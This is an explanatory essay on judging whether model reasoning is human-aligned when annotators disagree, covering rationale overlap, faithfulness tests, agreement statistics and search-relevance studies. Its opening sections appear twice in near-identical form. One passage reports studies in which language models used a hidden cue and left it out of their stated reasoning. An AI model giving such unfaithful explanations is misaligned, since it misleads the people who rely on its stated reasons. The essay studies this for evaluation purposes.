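# What counts as human-aligned reasoning when human annotators disagree

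## What it means to compare a model's reasoning with human reasoning

Researchers who build or test AI systems often want to know whether a system reasons the way people do. They usually ask people, called annotators, to judge a set of items, sometimes giving reasons, and then check how closely the system's output matches what the annotators recorded. The judgements used for comparison are called the reference standard. This method is harder to apply when annotators disagree, and they can disagree about the reasons even when they all reach the same conclusion.

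For *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had at least ten people judge each of 122 English sentence pairs from a standard test of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence is true, false or undecided given another. In one pair, the first sentence was "There are other reasons that wrecks cause fan excitement", and the statement to judge was "A cause for fan excitement can be wrecks". Everyone answered that the statement was most likely true. They also highlighted the words that mattered most for their answer, but agreement on the highlights was only 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

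Suppose a language model also answers "true" and marks "wrecks" and "excitement". It has reached the same conclusion as the annotators, but it is harder to say whether it reasoned in a human way, since the annotators left no single record of how they reached theirs.

### Three meanings of human-aligned reasoning

Human-aligned reasoning can mean that a model reaches the conclusions people reach. *CogGym* (2026), a large collection of tasks for comparing human and machine cognition, measures this. One score (R²) measures how well a model's responses track people's typical responses, and another measures how much the spread of the model's responses differs from the spread of people's. On the text tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 got an R² of 0.55, compared with 0.93 for a human reference and 0.07 for random answering. Both scores compare only responses, so a model could do well on them by reasoning in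 a way no person would.

A stricter meaning is that the model gives the reasons people give. A third is that its reasoning meets standards people would accept on reflection, whether or not anyone had already offered it.

The last two are easy to confuse, and one recent benchmark measures both. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,000 olympiad problems in mathematics and the sciences, each with a solution that human annotators had checked. An LLM judge (a language model that stands in for a human rater) scores how well a model's solution aligns with the human one on a scale from 1 to 5. A solution that gets the right answer by significantly different logic earns a 2. For a separate score, a judge decides whether the answer is right and the reasoning sound, with instructions to accept "a different but correct method" in full. The same valid proof could therefore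 get a poor mark for alignment and a perfect one for soundness. I don't think either instruction is a mistake, exactly, because the first score measures similarity to the human solution and the second measures correctness.

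## What it means to compare a model's reasoning with human reasoning

Researchers who build or test AI systems often want to know whether a system reasons the way people do. They usually ask people, called annotators, to judge each item in a set and sometimes to give a reason. They then check how closely the system's output matches these judgements, which are called the reference standard. This comparison becomes difficult when annotators disagree with each other, and they can disagree about the reasons even when they all agree on the conclusion.

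In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had at least ten people judge each of 122 English sentence pairs. The pairs came from a standard test of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence is true, false or undecided given another. In one pair, the first sentence was "There are other reasons that wrecks cause fan excitement", and the statement to judge was "A cause for fan excitement can be wrecks". Everyone answered that the statement was most likely true, but they barely agreed on which words mattered most for their answer. Agreement on the words they highlighted was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

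Suppose a language model also answers "true" and marks "wrecks" and "excitement". It has reached the same conclusion as the annotators, but it is harder to say whether it reasoned as a human would, because the annotators themselves did not all mark the same words.

### Three meanings of human-aligned reasoning

Human-aligned reasoning can mean that a model reaches the conclusions people reach. *CogGym* (2026), a large collection of tasks for comparing human and machine cognition, measures this. One of its scores (R²) measures how well a model's responses track people's typical responses, and another measures how much the spread of its responses differs from theirs. On the text tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 got an R² of 0.55, compared with 0.93 for a human reference and 0.07 for a random baseline. Both scores compare only responses, so a model could do well on them by reasoning in a way no person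 would.

A stricter meaning is that the model's reasons match those people give. A third meaning is that its reasoning meets standards people would accept on reflection, even if no one has reasoned that way before.

A model's reasoning can be sound without matching human reasoning, and *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. The benchmark contains more than 1,000 olympiad problems in mathematics and the sciences, each with a solution that human annotators checked. An LLM judge (a language model that stands in for a human rater) scores how well a model's solution aligns with the human one from 1 to 5, and a solution that gets the right answer by significantly different logic earns a 2. For the other score, a judge assesses whether the answer is right and the reasoning sound, under instructions that fully accept "a different but correct method". The same valid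 proof could therefore get a low score for alignment and a perfect one for soundness.

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. InternVL3.5-1B, a small model tested on the same benchmark, gave a matching answer on 21.6% of the problems, but only 8.6% of its solutions passed a judge that also checked the reasoning. Chen and colleagues reviewed by hand a sample of cases where the two results conflicted, and found that weak models often chose the correct option after a faulty argument.

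Agreement among people also doesn't guarantee that their reasons are good. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) borrows the terms "reliable" and "valid" from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Annotators can all misread a concept, or follow an ambiguous instruction, in the same way, and their labels will then be reliable but not valid. A model that reproduced those labels and gave the same reasons would share the annotators' reasoning without meeting the standard they would accept once someone pointed out the mistake.

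### What annotators record

A rationale is the reason an annotator records for a judgement. One of its two usual forms is the highlight, which marks the words or passages that support the judgement. Highlights are easy to compare, because a program can count the words two people both marked, but they hold fairly little information, because they don't show how the annotators interpreted those words. In another of Jiang and colleagues' sentence pairs, the first sentence mentioned a metaphor and the second called it a simile. Three annotators highlighted exactly those two words but gave three different labels. One thought that every metaphor is a simile, so the second sentence was true. Another thought that they are different figures of speech, so it was false. The third thought the writer might have produced a simile as well.

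The annotation software also affects how much annotators agree. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed more once they had to click each word separately instead of dragging the cursor across a phrase. Some of the measured disagreement over highlights may therefore come from imprecise dragging.

Free-text explanations state the relation between words that highlights leave out. In an example from *LiTEx* (2025), a study that sorts such explanations by type, two annotators had the same label and the same highlights, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't normally wear the two together, the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Free text gives more detail but is much harder to score automatically. Many datasets ask annotators to justify a label they were given, whereas Jiang and colleagues had each person explain their own choice, which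 seems to be better evidence of how that person was thinking.

Search evaluation uses a different kind of record, called a relevance judgement. An annotator, known as an assessor, reads a stated information need and a document and decides whether, or how far, the document answers it. In *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count retrieval and ranking among the basic tests of language understanding, usually run on collections such as MS MARCO and TREC. A relevance judgement is strictly a conclusion about a document, but it functions like a reason whenever a system has to find the evidence for an answer, because it determines what counts as evidence.

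In the last kind of record, the model writes out its reasoning and people rate the steps. Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that raters typically check whether each step is correct, whether the steps cohere and come in a logical order, and whether together they justify the answer. Chen and colleagues had people review solutions that two strong models, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote for 100 olympiad problems. The reviewers found logical errors in 46% of the key steps. Step ratings don't need a human rationale for comparison, so they come closest to testing whether people would accept the model's reasoning. But they still depend on raters agreeing about what makes a good step.

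### The single reference highlight

Much of the current practice for highlights goes back to one benchmark, *ERASER* (2019). DeYoung, Jain and colleagues created it to make results comparable when research groups were using different datasets and measures. They put seven datasets with human highlights into a common format, including film reviews, reports of medical trials and claims for fact-checking.

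DeYoung and colleagues scored models' highlights using intersection over union, a measure from computer vision. This overlap is the number of words in both highlights divided by the number of words in either. If a model marks four words, a person marks four, and they share three, the overlap is 3/5. A model's highlight counts as a match when its overlap with a reference passage exceeds 0.5. The benchmark also includes precision and recall for individual words, and a ranking measure for models that give every word a degree of importance. Where two or three annotators had marked the same text, DeYoung and colleagues mostly measured each annotator's agreement with the majority vote on each word.

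The ERASER paper did not claim to have found the best measures, and it called its leaderboard a "results board". *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on explaining hate speech detection still commonly follows ERASER, and that methods trained on human highlights assume one true label and one rationale, obtained by majority vote. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) objects to using a single reference for written explanations as well, because a valid explanation then scores lower when it differs from the one another person wrote.

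### Plausibility and faithfulness

A score against human rationales measures plausibility, meaning how closely a model's rationale matches the rationales people give. Some researchers instead use "plausibility" to mean how convincing a rationale seems to a reader, and treat the match with human highlights as a proxy for that. Faithfulness is how well the stated rationale reflects what produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many papers conflated plausibility and faithfulness, and argued for keeping them strictly separate.

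Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a rationale for it. If the rationale is convincing but had nothing to do with the prediction, that may be the worst outcome, because the judge will trust it. Developers can easily build such a system by training a separate text generator on human-written explanations and attaching it to the predictor. The generator will produce human-sounding reasons whatever the predictor did. An explanation can just as easily be accurate but unlike a human's. If a classifier relies on a quirk of formatting, an accurate highlight of what it used would mark that quirk, which no annotator would choose.

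Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a highlight by tampering with the input. ERASER has two such tests:

- comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence with the highlighted words removed
- sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

"Confidence" here is the probability the model gives to its original answer. A large drop on the first test suggests that the highlighted words mattered, and a small drop on the second suggests that they were enough. Neither formula uses a human rationale, so faithfulness scores depend only on how the model behaves. Plausibility scores depend on what people marked, so a high score on one measure doesn't imply a high score on the other.

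Explanations that agree better with human highlights can score worse on faithfulness. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues extracted one model's important words in two ways. One used the model's attention weights, internal numbers that govern how much each word contributes to later processing. The other used LIME, a method that alters the input repeatedly and observes how the output changes. The attention weights agreed better with human highlights (0.417 against 0.280) but did worse on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187). On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME did better on both measures, so there is no fixed trade-off between them. In 2026, Muscato and colleagues found a similar mismatch on English hate speech data. The training setup with the best overlap score, 0.557, had a comprehensiveness of 0.380, while another with an overlap score of 0.141 reached 0.479. The order reversed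 on sufficiency, another measure of faithfulness, which also has no single agreed test.

Written reasoning has the same problem. The literature review in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) covers experiments in which language models used a hidden cue to get the answer, then left the cue out of their stated reasoning. The omission doesn't always prove unfaithfulness because, as Sun points out, a model with a limited computation budget may write an incomplete account. Tampering tests are also less reliable for large models. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is removed from the text.

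Asking people directly whether an explanation is faithful doesn't help, because their ratings can only measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation.

People's explanations can also fail to identify what caused their judgements. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws on psychological research in which people lacked direct access to the processes behind their own judgements, and gave convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter had secretly switched. A human rationale is therefore good evidence of the reason someone would offer, but weaker evidence of what caused the judgement. A model that matches the rationale has matched the offered reason, but not necessarily the cause.

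### Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same judgement. It overstates agreement when both annotators give nearly every item the same label. Two assessors who reject almost every document will agree on almost all of them, even if they never pick out the same relevant one.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

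κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used each label at their actual rate but without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Take two assessors, A and B, who each judge 100 passages as relevant or not, in two invented cases:

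| Case | Both "relevant" | Only A | Only B | Both "not relevant" | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even labels | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Skewed labels | 2 | 4 | 4 | 90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

In the even case, each assessor calls half the passages relevant, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. In the skewed case, each calls only 6 passages relevant, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / 0.113, or about 0.29. Raw agreement is twelve points higher than in the even case, but kappa is about half as large. The low kappa is partly justified, because the assessors agreed on only two of the ten passages that at least one of them called relevant.

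Real ratings of model reasoning show a milder version of this. In *Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of reasoning across languages, people agreed 80% of the time on which answer to select (kappa 0.70) and 79% of the time on whether the reasoning contained enough information (kappa 0.53). These figures imply chance agreement of about 33% for the first question and 55% for the second, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the kappas.

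Kappa in this form handles two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, handles any number, tolerates missing judgements and can treat a near miss on a rating scale as less serious than a wide one. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between annotators on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same judgements were shuffled among the items. Jiang and colleagues applied alpha to highlights by treating each word as an item labelled either marked or unmarked. The 0.08 for the wrecks sentence is an alpha calculated this way.

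### A majority that nobody gave

A small example shows what can go wrong when researchers merge several annotators' highlights into one. Three annotators read a three-word text and agree on its label. The first highlights words 1 and 2, the second words 2 and 3, and the third words 1 and 3.

Any two of the three annotators share one word out of the three they mark between them, so each pair has an overlap of 1/3. This is the lowest overlap possible when two people each mark two words out of three, and choosing the words at random would give an average of 5/9. Alpha corrects for chance agreement. Two annotators mark each word and one doesn't, so two thirds of the comparisons between annotators are disagreements, whereas shuffling the labels would give one half on average. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/3) / (1/2), or −1/3, which means agreement is worse than chance.

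Each word has two votes out of three, so the majority highlight is the whole text. No annotator gave that highlight, since each left out one word. If it were the only reference, a model that highlights everything would still get full marks. The majority highlight also makes the annotators look more alike than they are. Each of them overlaps with it by 2/3, which clears ERASER's threshold of 0.5, but no two of them would count as a match for each other. Part of the reason is that each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority they are compared with.

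People disagree about what the reference standard for this text should be. Some think there is one right answer, which at least two of the three annotators have missed. Others think the standard is the spread of judgements, which a model should reproduce. Still others would keep a separate standard for each person or group, or would accept any highlight supported by defensible reasoning.

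## How far people differ in the reasons they give

In the invented three-word example, any two annotators' highlights had an overlap of 1/3. Real annotators can differ by about as much. The average overlap between annotators is 0.35 in HateXplain, a collection of English social media posts that researchers use to train and test hate speech detectors.

HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted words to support their choice. Muscato and colleagues compare it with HateBRXplain, a set of about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians. Two experts decided whether each of these comments was offensive.

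| | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per item | 3 | 2 experts |
| Possible labels | 3 | 2 |
| Alpha for labels | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Alpha for highlights | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Average overlap of highlights | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Muscato and colleagues label both overlap figures HateBRXplain, which must be a misprint. The lower figure, 0.35, almost certainly belongs to HateXplain, the English dataset, because they give the English results first elsewhere and HateXplain also has the lower alphas.

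If two people mark the same number of words, an overlap of 0.35 means they share about half of them, and 0.67 means they share about four fifths. Two HateXplain annotators with an average overlap would fall short of the 0.5 threshold in ERASER's test, which researchers routinely apply to models.

### Whether people agree less on reasons than on labels

Annotators agreed less on reasons than on labels for the Brazilian comments, but not for the English posts. Less agreement on reasons would be expected, since highlighting text involves many small decisions and choosing a label involves only one.

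Annotators can disagree on a label while reacting to many of the same words. One HateXplain post attacked liberals who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it merely offensive, but all three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". The two who chose hate speech had an overlap of 0.83 in the words they marked. The third also marked "idiot", "refugees" and "culture", and had overlaps of 0.56 and 0.44 with the others. It may be easier to spot the provocative words in a post than to say where offensiveness ends and hate speech begins. Tsukamoto and Li, in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, counted 919 posts, about 5% of the collection, on which the three annotators chose three different labels. The Brazilian experts had only two labels to choose from, which probably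 made labelling easier.

The two alphas in each column also measure agreement on different choices, a single choice for each post and a yes-or-no choice for each word, and each has its own chance level. A difference of 0.07 is therefore weak evidence that people agree more about reasons than about labels.

Annotators can agree on a label but highlight different parts of the text as their reasons for it. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 study of sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative, in which alpha, a measure of agreement, was close to 1 for the labels but only 0.3 for the highlights.

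### Different reasons for the same label

Most of the disagreement over highlights remained among annotators who had chosen the same label, so it did not arise only because people who reach different conclusions point to different evidence. In LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 sentence pairs by Jiang and colleagues, the average alpha for highlights was 0.22 across all annotators. Among annotators who had chosen the same label, it was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the label.

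The written explanations show what some of the differences were about. In one pair, a speaker complains of getting sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the statement to judge is "I'm so sick of summer". Two annotators judged it false. One pointed out that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other reasoned that someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer, when everything is alive. Only the first annotator assumed that both sentences were about the same season.

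Jiang and colleagues call this within-label variation, and found it in 16 of the 122 items, or 13%. That figure is hard to generalise, because they deliberately chose mostly items that had divided people before. In the published version, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), they report that no more than two of the five original annotators had agreed on a label for 60 of the items, three had agreed on 50, and all five had agreed on 12.

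*LiTEx* reports a much higher figure. It sorts the explanations for 1,002 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, an older dataset with three explanations for each item, into eight categories.

| Category | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same person or thing |
| Syntactic | A change of sentence structure that keeps the meaning |
| Semantic | Related word meanings, such as synonyms or opposites |
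| Pragmatic | What a speaker implies or takes for granted |
| Absence of mention | Information that the first sentence doesn't give |
| Logical structure conflict | Logical constraints, such as "only" or "none" |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts, such as that fire is hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Social norms, customs and typical causes |

On 613 items (61%), the explanations fell into more than one category, even though they all supported the same label. The share was 78% for statements that were true given the first sentence, 57% for false ones and 48% for undecided ones. The categories seem reliable, because two people who independently sorted 201 other explanations had a kappa of 0.86.

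The gap between 13% and 61% comes partly from different definitions. Jiang and colleagues looked for different understandings of the text, whereas the LiTEx categories describe the kind of argument an explanation makes. "Tall and short are not the same" counts as semantic, but "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as a logical conflict. Many readers would call these the same reason in different words. The categories can also hide real differences, since two explanations that appeal to very different social norms both count as inferential knowledge.

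The e-SNLI explanations also came from people who had to justify a label they were given, so the 61% figure is better evidence of how many kinds of justification a label can have than of how many ways people reached it. The figure still matters for model evaluation, since a model's explanation could differ from a human reference just because it uses another legitimate kind of argument.

Highlights hide much of this, as the "sweatshirt" and "tank top" example showed. Two annotators can also mark different words while making essentially the same point. The overlap between highlights may therefore overstate how much people's reasons differ when it is low and understate it when it is high.

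### Whether people who share a reason also share a label

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same eight categories to data in which annotators had chosen their own labels. The researchers used LiveNLI and a set of 500 items that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues created for *VariErr NLI* to separate valid differences from mistakes. For each dataset, they looked at four annotators who had judged many of the same items.

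One LiveNLI item shows what they were comparing. The first sentence describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The statement is that the hunches weren't realistic. The four annotators responded as follows:

- w1 chose "undecided", because the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic (absence of mention).
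- w4 chose "false", because someone planning to write about a topic probably has informed opinions on it (inferential knowledge).
- w7 chose "false", because the author gave evidence for the hunches (inferential knowledge).
- w8 chose "false", because the text doesn't say that the hunches were unrealistic (absence of mention).

Four people form six pairs. Three pairs agree on the label and two agree on the category, but only one pair agrees on both.

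Hong and colleagues made both comparisons over the whole dataset, taking two annotators at a time and correcting for chance:

- κ(T | L) = agreement on the category, counting only items where the two annotators chose the same label
- κ(L | T) = agreement on the label, counting only items where their explanations fell into the same category

In both datasets, κ(L | T) was higher. People usually chose the same label when they gave the same kind of reason, but often gave different kinds of reason for the same label. Hong and colleagues treat annotation as reasoning followed by choosing a label, and conclude that most of the variation arises in the reasoning.

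The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. Some categories nearly determine the label by definition. If an annotator explains that the first sentence doesn't mention something, the obvious label is "undecided", and that label did dominate the category in every dataset examined. Some agreement on labels is therefore built into κ(L | T), whether people think of the label or the reason first. An annotator could also have chosen a label by intuition and found the reason afterwards.

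How well agreement on a label predicts similar reasons depends on the dataset. Hong and colleagues calculated the overlap between annotators' categories as they did for highlights, dividing the number of shared categories by the number of all categories used. On the VariErr items, the overlap was 0.76 when all four annotators chose the same label and 0.50 when they chose three different labels. On LiveNLI, the corresponding figures were 0.62 and 0.54, and annotators who split two against two had an overlap of 0.60, almost the same as when all four agreed.

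Individual annotators also had persistent preferences. On the 115 LiveNLI items that all four annotators judged, w4 relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and w8 in 16%. Because the items were the same, they can't account for the difference. A model whose explanations resembled w4's would look considerably less human if w8 had written the reference explanations.

### The same people judging a text and an image

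Some disagreement might disappear if annotators had more evidence. A photograph, for example, would settle some of what the caption "a man is outside" leaves open. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a new dataset, VariNLI-VE. It contains 225 statements, each paired with an image caption and labelled "undecided" given that caption in the original data. Five people judged each statement against its caption and later against the image the caption described. Each time, they chose a label, wrote an explanation and rated their confidence from 1 to 6, which produced 2,250 annotations.

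The images did not clearly reduce disagreement. Riedler and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is 0 when all five people choose the same label and rises as their choices spread out. A four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. Average entropy was 0.47 for captions and 0.54 for images. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.15, so the data are consistent with no change or a modest increase in disagreement, but hardly with a substantial fall.

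Average disagreement was stable, but most items changed. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. On another 22, the amount of disagreement stayed the same but the disputed labels changed. On 27 items, all five annotators agreed both times, but on a different label the second time. Nothing changed on the remaining 28. An image can settle a question that the caption left open, but it also adds details that people can interpret differently.

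Riedler and colleagues then compared each person's two explanations on the 170 items where the amount or makeup of the disagreement had changed, which gave 850 pairs. In 414 pairs the label and the reason both changed, and in 234 both stayed the same. In 157 pairs the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. Most of the remaining pairs were too vague to classify or had a new label with the old reason. A second person independently classified 101 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 89% of them (kappa 0.74).

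Among the people who kept their label and whose reasons were clear enough to compare, 40% changed their reason. The evidence had changed between the two judgements, so this isn't quite the within-label variation found in LiveNLI. Someone who has just seen a photograph will naturally mention what is in it. But the result shows that the same person can keep a label while changing the reason for it.

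Annotators were somewhat less confident about the items that divided them, but they were still fairly confident. For captions, average confidence was 5.39 out of 6 when all five annotators agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. The figures for images were almost the same (5.41 and 4.76). This is evidence against random guessing, though a person who has misread a sentence can be confident too.

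The study has some limits. Annotators always saw the caption first, so that the image wouldn't influence how they read the text, but this order might have affected their second judgement. Three of the 21 annotators were on the research team, although they never formed a majority on an item and the main results held without them. Every statement had started out as "undecided", so it isn't clear whether images would have the same effect on statements that the caption clearly supports or contradicts.

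Riedler and colleagues also gave the items to 13 models that can process text and images. They compared the probability each model gave to each of the three labels with the share of people who chose it, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. The best scores were 0.185 on captions and 0.388 on images. Every model was further from the human judgements on images than on captions, and the models' uncertainty was only weakly related to people's.

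### Lawyers marking the decisive facts

Experts might agree more than crowdworkers who judge everyday sentences, since those crowdworkers have little training for the task. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two specialists in international human rights law. The lawyers read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant said the state had violated, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the facts behind their prediction. This gave 76 case-article pairs.

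The lawyers agreed little on which words to highlight, with an average kappa of 0.24. Individual kappas ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and only 13 of the 76 were above 0.4. The average case was 2,764 words long, and the lawyers marked 485 and 373 words on average. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that both lawyers marked roughly 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 if they had marked words at random.

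Xu and colleagues worked with the lawyers on a taxonomy of possible causes of disagreement. Some lie in the material. The Convention's abstract wording allows several legal interpretations, the court's account of the facts may be unclear or repetitive, and the annotation task may leave out information that a lawyer needs. Others lie in the annotators and include carelessness, personal views, legal training and familiarity with a case. The taxonomy also covers changes over time in case law and in an individual's judgement.

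They then looked for measurable signs of these causes and tested whether each was associated with lower agreement. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition were unrelated to agreement.

| Condition | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's database had omitted the allegation | 0.278 | 0.086 | < 0.001 |
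| The allegation fell under Article 6 (fair trial) | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| The judges were divided on the outcome | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.002 |
| The court listed the case as a "key case" | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.856 |

The omitted allegations had the largest effect. The court's database mostly records an applicant's main complaint and leaves out subsidiary ones, which Xu and colleagues had to recover from the judgments. The lawyers said they needed to know whether a complaint was main or subsidiary, because this changed how they read the facts. Article 6 presented a similar problem because it has several parts and the task didn't specify which of them the applicant was relying on. Agreement also tended to be lower for longer accounts, though the correlation with the number of paragraphs was modest (−0.27).

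The result for divided judges was unexpected, since a case that splits the court should also split two lawyers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law had become settled by the time of the annotation. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

Xu and colleagues also report that the lawyers agreed more on the facts when they predicted different outcomes (0.34) than when they predicted the same one (0.23). This finding is hard to use because, according to their description of the coding, the higher figure belongs to cases where the predictions were the same, which would make the result unsurprising.

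The study tested seven conditions on 76 pairs, so some of the weaker associations could be due to chance. Only the results for omitted allegations and divided judges would pass a standard correction for the number of tests. Missing information about the task was the strongest predictor of disagreement, so better instructions might reduce it.

The same highlights served as a reference standard for six models that predict case outcomes. The models' kappas were about 0.12 with one lawyer and slightly under 0.10 with the other. These are low, but the lawyers' kappa with each other was only 0.24, so a model that agreed with one lawyer as well as the other lawyer did would score 0.24. Giving the models the text of the relevant article improved their predictions but barely changed their agreement with the lawyers.

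### Where the differences come from

Several causes recur across these studies under different names. One is ambiguous text. In a LiveNLI item, the first sentence says that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The statement to be judged is that he has a very large pundit following because of his position on air strikes. One annotator took "most pundits" to mean a large following. Another objected that it could mean two pundits out of three. Others accepted that he had a following and asked whether his position on air strikes was the reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found 28 items on which annotators had taken different parts of the statement to be its main point, and so were in effect answering different questions.

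People also fill gaps with different background assumptions. The annotator who thought the author's hunches were probably realistic assumed that writers know their subject, which the text doesn't say. The lawyers also had to rely on assumptions when they didn't know whether a complaint was central to a case.

People who share an interpretation may still differ in how much evidence they require. In one LiveNLI item, the text describes wax models of the river gods on display in a museum, and annotators judged the statement that thousands of people come to see them. Most called it undecided because the text gives no visitor numbers. One called it true because museums generally attract many people. Annotators had to judge whether a statement was "most likely to be true" and decide for themselves how likely that had to be.

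This was one of the 12 items on which all five original annotators had agreed. Jiang and colleagues had planned to use those items to catch inattentive workers, but found that people who gave other answers often had legitimate explanations. Thresholds may also differ consistently between people. On the items they shared, annotator w7 chose "undecided" for 52% of labels and w4 for 26%. Individual hesitation can't explain much of the spread in LiveNLI, because annotators could select several labels if they were unsure but selected only one in 83% of responses.

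The last shared cause is people's highlighting habits, which affect how they record a reason rather than what the reason is. Some annotators mark a whole clause where others mark one word. In LiveNLI, people's explanations mentioned only 57% of the words they had highlighted, so many of the other words were probably highlighted because they were next to an important one. Highlight length also varied with the kind of argument in the LiTEx data, where explanations based on sentence structure had the longest highlights and those based on outside knowledge had short ones.

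Such habits probably don't account for most of the lawyers' disagreement. If the lawyer who marked less had chosen only words that the other also marked, their kappa would have been about 0.85, assuming highlights and a case of average length. Their actual kappa was 0.24, so the two must often have marked different passages. The lawyers complained that the court's accounts were repetitive, so some of those passages may describe the same event.

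## How far people differ about what is relevant, and when it changes a result

The two human rights lawyers mostly marked different facts, so a model's score depended partly on which lawyer supplied the reference. This may not matter to someone who only wants to find the best of several models, because the models could rank in the same order under either lawyer's highlights. Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this possibility for decades and have usually found that people disagree a great deal about which documents are relevant, but that the ranking of systems hardly changes when one person's judgements replace another's.

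### How researchers test search systems

A search test needs a fixed set of documents, a set of queries and judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Many tests come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Research groups submit the ranked list of documents their system returned for each query. Nobody can read millions of documents per query, so the organisers collect the top documents from all the lists into a pool. Usually a single assessor judges the pool for a query, and documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

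Each list then gets a score. One common score, average precision, is higher when relevant documents appear earlier in the list. Suppose only two documents are relevant, and a system puts them first and third. The share of documents that are relevant is 1/1 down to first place and 2/3 down to third place. Average precision is the mean of these two shares, 0.83. If another assessor accepts only the document in third place, the same list scores 0.33. The organisers average each system's scores over all the queries and rank the systems by the result.

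Kendall's tau, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, measures how similar two rankings are:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four systems form six pairs. Suppose one assessor's judgements rank them A, B, C, D and another's rank them A, C, B, D. Only B and C change places, so five of the six pairs keep their order and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. If the second ranking were D, A, B, C, three pairs would keep their order and the three involving D would reverse, so tau would be 0. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

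Researchers often treat a Kendall's tau of 0.9 as the threshold for a reliable ranking, but in a large test many pairs of systems can still swap order at that level. With 75 systems, about 139 of the 2,775 pairs would have swapped.

### Different judgements, similar rankings

The best-known experiment on this is in Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. It compared judgements from the original assessor and two others for each of 48 queries from the fourth TREC. The sets of documents that two assessors called relevant had an overlap of between 0.42 and 0.49, which means that if both accepted the same number of documents, they shared only about 60 to 65% of them.

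Voorhees then built many alternative sets of judgements by choosing one of the three assessors for each query. The organisers could have ended up with any of these sets if they had assigned the queries differently. She ranked the systems under each set and compared the rankings. The average tau was 0.938, according to NIST, so only about 3% of pairs of systems swapped order. The results were similar with other queries, other scores, and judgements from groups instead of individuals.

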